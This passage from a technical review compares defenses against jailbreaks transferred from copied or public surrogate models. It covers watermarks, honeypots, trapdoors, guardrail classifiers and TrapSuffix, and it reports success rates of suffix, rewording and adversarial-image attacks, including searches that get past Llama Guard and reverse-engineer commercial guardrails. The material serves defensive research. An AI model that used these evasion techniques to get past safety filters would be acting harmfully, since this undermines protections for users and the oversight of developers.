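An owner can also plant a particular behavior in the copy. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. The owner secretly chooses some trigger images, made by splicing ordinary images together, and a label for them. The more a query resembles the triggers, the further the defense shifts the answer toward the secret label. It also sometimes returns the secret label outright. The copier never sees a trigger, but the copy learns this pattern and often gives the secret label when the owner later tests it with a trigger.

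Xu and colleagues tried ten copying methods, including several designed to get around defenses, against a classifier of 200 bird species. In the worst case, the copy gave the secret label for 25.6% of the triggers, compared with 4.0% for the best earlier watermarking method. The owner would therefore need about a fortieth as many queries to confirm the copying.

The copies were also less accurate, averaging 38.7% on birds, compared with 56% to 61% under four other marking methods. With a target that had only ten classes, they averaged 76.7%, compared with 82% to 86% under the other methods. This is probably partly because the method changes answers and sometimes flips labels, so it is also a form of output perturbation. The comparisons don't include an unprotected target, so they don't show how much accuracy the defense removed in total. Xu and colleagues were concerned with copiers who want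 the classifier's abilities and did not test whether attacks transferred.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to waste a copier's queries on useless knowledge. For each professional field, they collected 1,500 questions whose answers are correct but hardly help a model do the work, such as questions about obsolete medical theories. If a user's queries look like copying, the defense adds a mention of one of these topics to each reply. Some copying programs choose their next question from topics in the last answer, so they ask about the added topic and get an answer that mentions more such topics. In one run of 200 queries, over 90% of the queries after detection were about this material.

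The defense was much less effective against copiers who chose their questions in other ways, and had almost no effect on those who used a fixed list. It would therefore probably have done little against Angell and colleagues, who used a fixed set of instructions. Splitting 500 queries among 20 sessions also reduced the defense's effect on agreement between copy and target from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, which is within the variation between runs.

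### Whether the copy becomes a worse surrogate

Watermark designers generally try not to damage the copy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* formally requires that marking not lower a student model's accuracy. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a newer watermark, compared students trained on marked and unmarked solutions to math problems. The table shows its results alongside those of Sander and colleagues and of Dai and Dong, who also tested an older watermark called DRW.

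| Defense | What the researchers measured | Copy without the defense | Copy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW watermark | Average score on four benchmarks | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| SynthID-Text watermark | Accuracy on math problems | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| TextSeal watermark | Accuracy on math problems | 75.5% | 79.9% |
| DRW watermark | Agreement with the target | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| Dai and Dong's honeypot | Agreement with the target | 44.0% | 37.8% |

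The first three rows measure the copy's ability, which is little evidence of its fidelity. DRW is the only direct evidence here that a text watermark lowers fidelity, and the effect is tiny. Agreement fell on four of the five tests and rose on the other, with differences not much larger than the variation between runs. Only the honeypot clearly lowered fidelity, but it isn't a watermark because it leaves no mark for the owner to find.

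A calculation suggests why a watermark should also do little to the gradients an attacker needs. Suppose a copy learns KGW's altered probabilities perfectly. Let $\ell_v$ be the score that the unmarked model gives to the next token *v*, and let $p'(u)$ be the marked probability of each possible token *u*. For any part of the input *x* that lies before the few tokens that determine the lists, the copy's gradient is

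$$\nabla_x \log p'(v)=\nabla_x \ell_v-\sum_u p'(u)\,\nabla_x \ell_u$$

Without the watermark, the formula would be the same but with the original probabilities $p(u)$. The watermark adds a constant to some scores, but the lists don't depend on *x*, so the constant disappears from the gradient and only the weights in the average change. If only two tokens are plausible, this changes the gradient's length but not its direction. With more plausible tokens, the direction can also shift somewhat.

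An attack suffix comes before the reply, so it stops affecting the lists after the reply's first few tokens. Real copies are imperfect, so the gradients could differ more than this calculation suggests. But a copier would usually make the same mistakes without a watermark.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues trained one copy of a model on marked text and another on unmarked text, then compared how their weights changed. They treated the second copy's change as the direction of ordinary learning, and defined the watermark direction as the part of the first copy's change at right angles to it. Moving the weights a short way along the watermark direction erased the mark, while much larger moves in the direction of ordinary learning did not. This fits the idea that the mark is mostly separate from what the copy learns about the task. But the two directions are at right angles by definition, and the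 researchers did not examine how the copy's answers respond to changes in its input.

Planted traces could affect gradients more if the owner designed them to do so. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) plants "trapdoors" in an image classifier, artificial weaknesses meant to be easier for an attacker's search to find than natural ones. The owner can then recognize attacks that use them. Even when attackers removed the trapdoors from a model, attacks computed on the cleaned version did not transfer to the protected classifier.

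This suggests a way to combine marking with protection. If a copy inherited trapdoors from the target's answers, attacks computed on the copy might fall into them. But an attacker who knew about the trapdoors might find ways to avoid them, and jailbreaks of language models may not behave like attacks on image classifiers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a planted backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, made copying less effective, but that is a different benefit from stopping attacks from transferring.

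None of these studies measured whether jailbreaks transferred less often from copies of a marked language model. Ordinary watermarks barely change the copy, so any reduction in jailbreaks would more likely come from deterring copiers or helping owners ban them.

### What an owner can do with a mark

An attacker who only wants to compute jailbreaks can keep the surrogate on a private computer, so the owner sees only the finished jailbreak and has none of the surrogate's replies to test. A 20-token suffix is too short to reveal a watermark like the one in the first example. It would contain about 5 green tokens by chance, and the owner would need to find about 15 for evidence as strong as in that example. The attacker also picks the suffix's tokens for their effect on the reply, so the tokens may not follow the surrogate's usual preferences.

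Even when the owner can test a copy for the watermark, the result may not show which account to ban. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user or organization. An owner who had stored each account's answers could in principle test the copy against each set separately, because Sander and colleagues found a stronger signal when they used the copy's actual training data. But the ban would come after the copier had collected the answers, and the copier could keep using the copy as a surrogate.

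Deterrence should work better on companies that sell or publish their models, because others can test those models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks on the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and says that selected organizations can already use its watermark detector. If the risk of exposure stopped a company from publishing a copy, attackers would lose a possible surrogate like Vicuna. Finding the watermark after publication would be too late to keep the copy from them.

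## What attackers can do without a copy, and what defends against it

An attacker can avoid every measure described so far by computing a jailbreak on a public model that was never trained on the target's outputs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report success rates from zero to above 90% for such attacks. Much of the spread comes from differences in which model the researchers attacked and what they counted as a success.

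### Text attacks from public models

Newer targets resist transferred suffixes much better than older ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), Zou and colleagues' method succeeded 98.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a suffix computed on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

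Results vary widely even on GPT-3.5. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of about 20% on that model, and little success on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports between 2% and 14% on GPT-3.5, depending on the surrogate. These studies used different suffixes, requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5. The table adds results from *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) on newer models.

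| Study | Surrogate | Target | Success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 21% | Two automated judges that had to agree |
| Biswas and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 20% | Two automated judges that had to agree |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | 14% | GPT-4o |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 11% | GPT-4o |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | GPT-4o |
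| Lian and colleagues | Public models | GPT-4.1 | 31% | Classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak test suite |
| Lian and colleagues | Public models | GPT-5 | 0% | Classifier from HarmBench |

Without any attack, GPT-4.1 complied with 16% of Lian and colleagues' harmful requests, so the suffixes added only 15 percentage points. Their own attack searches for fluent additions to a request and accepts any harmful answer, rather than aiming for an answer with one fixed opening. With Vicuna as the surrogate, it succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5. Every earlier method they tried on GPT-5 scored zero.

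They attribute the low rates on GPT-5 mainly to a separate content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, and say the model had often begun to comply when the filter cut it off. But according to the error message they quote, the prompt triggered the filter, so the filter may have stopped some requests before the model answered. Either way, an attacker couldn't have learned how to get past the filter from even a perfect copy of GPT-5, because the copy wouldn't include it.

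Some recent closed models look more vulnerable in other tests. *JailBound* computed prompts on a surrogate, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and reports average transfer success of 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure averages two methods of choosing prompts. The method that pushed the surrogate hardest did worse on all three targets, scoring 38.2% on Gemini 3 Pro compared with 56.8% for the other. The paper suggests that the most extreme prompts fit the surrogate too closely.

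An attacker can therefore raise the baseline by searching differently or by picking better public models. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes collected from several public models. It found that how well a similar earlier generator worked on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models had supplied its training suffixes.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. One attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 in 11.9% of single tries, but on 44% of requests when the attacker could use every permitted try.

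The choice of judge can make an even larger difference to the measured success rate. Lin and colleagues developed an attack that rewords a request, using BERT to choose the new words. It succeeded on 97.7% of requests to GPT-4 when success was measured by a count of refusal phrases. The rate was 63.6% when success also required GPT-4 to judge the reply harmful, even though the attack then used that judgment to guide its search.

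### Misread images and true jailbreaks

Many of the highest published success rates come from attacks that use altered images, and most of those attacks aren't jailbreaks. A model that accepts images first passes them through an image encoder, which turns each picture into numbers the language model can use. Several encoders are public, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. An attacker can alter one picture until public encoders represent it much like a second picture, then give the altered picture to a closed model.

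*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) did this with three CLIP encoders and reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain how this line of work measures success in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The closed model describes both the altered picture and the one it is meant to resemble, GPT-4o scores how similar the descriptions are, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. A successful attack makes the model misdescribe a picture, but doesn't get it to give help it was trained to refuse.

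Newer closed models are still vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models from seven companies and raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.3 points over the best earlier method. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report further improvements. They suggest that language models may inherit the weaknesses of their image encoders, many of which companies take from public sources. An imitation defense cannot affect this kind of attack, because the public encoders were not trained on the target's answers.

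A misread image can still do harm. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that are supposed to respect a price limit. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which of two public models was the surrogate, and 41% with both. Adding two more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. The paper attributes most of the transfer to what CLIP-based models share. In a small test on encoders themselves, the attack worked 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and 39% to 52% on three alternatives.

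Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, studied true jailbreaks. They computed one image on a public Qwen model and showed it to other models alongside many different harmful requests, with a language model judging the replies. On three small closed models, success averaged 32.3%, compared with 20.0% for the same requests without the attack. (The second figure is high partly because they left out the most harmful requests.)

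The gain was between 10 and 14 points on each model. Judging by the percentages, each rate appears to come from only about 50 requests, so the gain on any one model could be due to chance, though the rate rose on all three. Larger models may be harder to attack this way. Among open Qwen models, the attack generally transferred less well as the target grew from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and better when the surrogate was larger.

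Cui and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that combines an image with a suffix. It succeeded 97.8% of the time on the surrogate but averaged 20.0% on five other open models, which answered 40.6% of the requests without any attack. An image tailored to one model can thus make others more likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues' own method reached 71.1% on the same five models by restricting the search to patterns that survive changes in position, angle and size. This made the image depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities without making the surrogate more like the targets.

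### Public models that learned from closed ones

Besides Vicuna, other public models may have learned from closed models' answers. The September 2026 government advisory accuses several companies of copying American models, and some of those companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish model weights. An attacker who downloads such a model benefits from queries someone else already sent, and later defenses cannot retract the answers.

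Such models may be especially good surrogates for the models they learned from, but this remains a conjecture. Two of the studies above allow a rough check, because they computed suffixes on both Vicuna and other public models and tested them on GPT-3.5.

The comparison by Biswas and colleagues is more useful because their version of Vicuna was built on Llama 2, so it shared its pretraining with the other surrogate, Llama 2's own chat model. If learning from ChatGPT gave Vicuna a special advantage, its suffixes should have worked better on GPT-3.5 than on models Vicuna hadn't learned from.

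| Target | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Vicuna | Vicuna's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 20.5% | 24.5% | 4.0 points |
| Mistral | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 points |
| MPT | 26.5% | 29.0% | 2.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | −1.0 point |

Vicuna's suffixes did slightly better on the three open models and slightly worse on GPT-3.5. Each rate comes from 200 requests, so a difference between two rates has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The results show no sign of a special advantage but don't rule out a modest one.

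Du and colleagues found that suffixes from Vicuna worked on 2% of requests to GPT-3.5, while those from Qwen worked on 5% and those from Llama 3 on 14%. Vicuna's suffixes also did badly on the other closed models, working on 1% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3% to GPT-4.1 Mini, so Vicuna may simply have been a poor surrogate in this study. Its weak refusals could be one reason. Cui and colleagues also saw weaker transfer from the surrogate most willing to comply without an attack.

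Neither study was designed to test the conjecture. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers in 2023, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT afterwards, so the researchers may have attacked a version quite different from the one Vicuna imitated. Public models also learn from many sources, which could reduce the influence of any one closed model.

Other results suggest that attacks transfer better between models that are related in some way. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired several closed models that accept images with open models thought likely to behave similarly. Attacks from these open models worked better than attacks from randomly chosen ones. But the paper assumed the similarity without measuring it, and the paired models could share a developer, an image encoder or training methods without one having learned from the other.

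The controlled experiment proposed earlier for private copies would test this conjecture too.

### Attacks that query the target directly

An attacker can also improve a prompt without a surrogate, by watching how the target responds. Lian and colleagues tested two methods in which another language model revises the prompt after each reply. These succeeded on 41% and 43% of requests to GPT-4.1, 10 to 12 percentage points more than transferred suffixes. Like the suffixes, they failed completely on GPT-5.

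Other attackers use a surrogate only to generate possible changes to a prompt, and use the target's replies to decide which changes to keep. The rewording attack by Lin and colleagues is an extreme case because its surrogate, BERT, only fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. The attack needed an average of 2.9 queries to the target for each success. Since BERT hardly resembles GPT-4 and was not trained on its outputs, preventing imitation would not weaken this attack.

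These methods reduce the most that an imitation defense can achieve. Let $A_{\text{copy}}$ be the attack success rate with a copy, $A_{\text{public}}$ the rate with the best public surrogate, and $A_{\text{query}}$ the rate from querying the target directly, all with the same budget. If the attacker chooses the most successful method, removing the copy lowers the success rate by at most

$$A_{\text{copy}}-\max(A_{\text{public}},\,A_{\text{query}})$$

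provided that the copy was the best option. On GPT-4.1, the public rate was 31% for suffixes and the query rate was 43%. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy would raise success to 50%. Compared with the public suffixes alone, a perfect defense would seem to remove 19 points, but an attacker who switched to querying the target would lose only 7. With the attack that Lian and colleagues computed on Vicuna, which reached 47%, the loss would be about 3 points.

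If an attacker can try several methods on each request, preventing copying blocks only the requests that no other method can jailbreak. The other methods may fail on different requests, so together they could succeed on more than any one of them alone, which would make the defense's benefit smaller. Calculating that benefit requires results for individual requests, because average success rates don't show which requests each method succeeds on.

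A copy matters more if the attacker can send the target only a few queries. If the attacker uses the copy only to guide a search against the target, a worse copy would mainly make the search longer, because the attacker can use the target's replies to correct the copy's errors. An imitation defense would then increase the number of queries an attack needs, and a study that measured only eventual success could miss this benefit.

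### Classifiers outside the model

An owner can also defend against the attack itself. For instance, Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which check requests and replies regardless of how the attacker found the jailbreak.

Du and colleagues compared several such classifiers on 100 harmful requests, using three open models and five ways of searching for a suffix. The attackers searched on the target models themselves, which are better surrogates than any copy could be. GPT-4o judged the replies.

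| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Added delay | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 36% | 0.09 seconds | 13.1 GB |
| Llama Guard, checking requests | 26% | 0.38 seconds | 15.2 GB |
| SelfDefend, checking the intent of requests | 3% | 1.77 seconds | 13.3 GB |
| WildGuard, checking requests | 0.4% | 2.30 seconds | 28.9 GB |
| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 0.3% | 10.44 seconds | 15.7 GB |

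Among the classifiers, Llama Guard let through about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all of them. The filter for improbable text worked against meaningless strings of tokens, reducing the gradient-based attack's success rate on Vicuna from 71% to 9%. It did nothing against some other searches, including one that produces readable text.

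The memory required is modest for a company that runs a much larger main model, but users would notice an extra ten seconds per request. The comparison doesn't report how many harmless requests each classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score a perfect zero.

The attackers also didn't try to get past the classifiers, and Lin and colleagues show how much that can change. A newer version of Llama Guard reduced their attack on a Llama 2 model from 100% to 11.2%. When they took the filter into account during the search, success rose to 60.7%. (These figures count replies without refusal phrases, so fewer of the replies may have been useful to an attacker.)

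Attackers can also imitate external filters. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) matched the rules of three commercial systems more than 92% of the time, for under $85 per system.

### Training against attacks from public models

PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' training method for image classifiers, directly lowers the baseline. On ImageNet, a PubDef classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack they tried, compared with 36% for the best classifier trained by conventional methods for resisting attacks. Honest users lost little accuracy, since the PubDef classifier scored 78% on unaltered images, compared with 80% for an undefended classifier.

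PubDef does better against this threat because it prepares a classifier for attacks built using public models. Conventional methods prepare it for an attacker who knows its weights, which is harder. But the owner cannot train against every public model, and an attacker may find one that the training didn't cover or choose a surrogate that is similarly robust.

A language-model version of PubDef could compute suffixes on public models and train the target to refuse requests that contain them. This would be harder than defending against image attacks, which change pixels within a fixed limit, because a jailbreak can be almost any text.

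### Training that spoils the search for a suffix

Du and colleagues try to make the search itself go wrong. They choose 100 rare pieces of text as traps and slightly retrain the model so that a search is drawn toward them. One part of the training compares a random suffix *S* with a version *S′* in which a trap replaces some of the text. If $\ell$ is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to begin a harmful answer, the training minimizes

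$$\max\bigl(0,\;\ell(S')-\ell(S)+\gamma\bigr)$$

This term reaches zero once the trap lowers the attacker's loss by at least $\gamma$. With the paper's value of $\gamma = 0.42$, the trap must make the harmful opening about 1.5 times as likely, which counts as an improvement in the attacker's search. A second part of the training keeps the attacker's loss high whenever a trap is present, so following the traps shouldn't produce a working jailbreak. A third makes the gradient favor the traps. The last teaches the model to answer harmlessly without refusing, which fools attackers who stop as soon as the refusals disappear.

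If an attack succeeds anyway, the owner can look for traps in the suffix and trace the attack. The paper counts a traced jailbreak as stopped, and by that measure TrapSuffix reduced attack success from 53% to 1%. The paper's summary gives the figure as below 0.01%, but the paper reports its results as fractions, so 0.01 means 1%. The next table separates attacks that failed from those that succeeded but were traced. Each row covers 300 attempts, 100 on each of the three models.

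| Search method | Jailbreaks without the defense | Jailbreaks with it | Of those, traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' gradient search | 106 | 9 | 4 |
| Faster variant of the gradient search | 91 | 5 | 1 |
| Genetic search | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| Simulated annealing | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| Search designed for transfer | 208 | 91 | 91 |
| Total | 800 | 124 | 109 |

The attack success rate fell from 53% to 8% even when traces were not counted as successes for the defender, but WildGuard and GuardReasoner did better without relying on traces. Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from the search designed for transfer, which still worked in 30% of attempts.

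Tracing prevents harm only if the owner blocks the request before the model answers. The paper sets its threshold at a level that about 80% of ordinary texts do not exceed, so up to one in five honest requests could trigger a false alarm. The actual rate could be much lower, but an owner would need to measure it before blocking requests.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the traps and avoided them. The gradient search failed on all 25 requests, even with a much larger search budget. Zero successes in 25 tries is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. It also isn't clear which part of the training was responsible, because the attack still failed every time when the researchers removed any one or two of the four parts.

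The main advantage of TrapSuffix is that it adds just 16 megabytes of memory and almost no delay. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.5 points for Qwen, 0.7 for Llama 3 and 4.2 for Vicuna. Scores on a science test fell for Qwen and rose for the other two.

In the test most relevant to transfer attacks, Du and colleagues gave the attacker the original public model while the owner ran a retrained, private version. Suffixes computed on the original never worked on the retrained version, although the two models were otherwise identical. Such retraining could help companies that build private products on public models. Du and colleagues didn't test the retrained models against suffixes from unrelated public models, the attack most owners of closed models face.

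Developers of public models might also use TrapSuffix to make their models worse surrogates, but the evidence that this works is weak. The average success rate against three closed targets fell from 15.0% to 10.7% for suffixes from Llama 3, stayed at 10.3% for those from Qwen, and rose from 2.0% to 3.7% for those from Vicuna. Attackers could also keep using older versions without the traps.

TrapSuffix applies only to attacks that search for a suffix step by step. Du and colleagues exclude attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt, such as the rewording methods that worked better than transferred suffixes on GPT-4.1. The model's owner would still need a classifier or better refusal training to stop those attacks.
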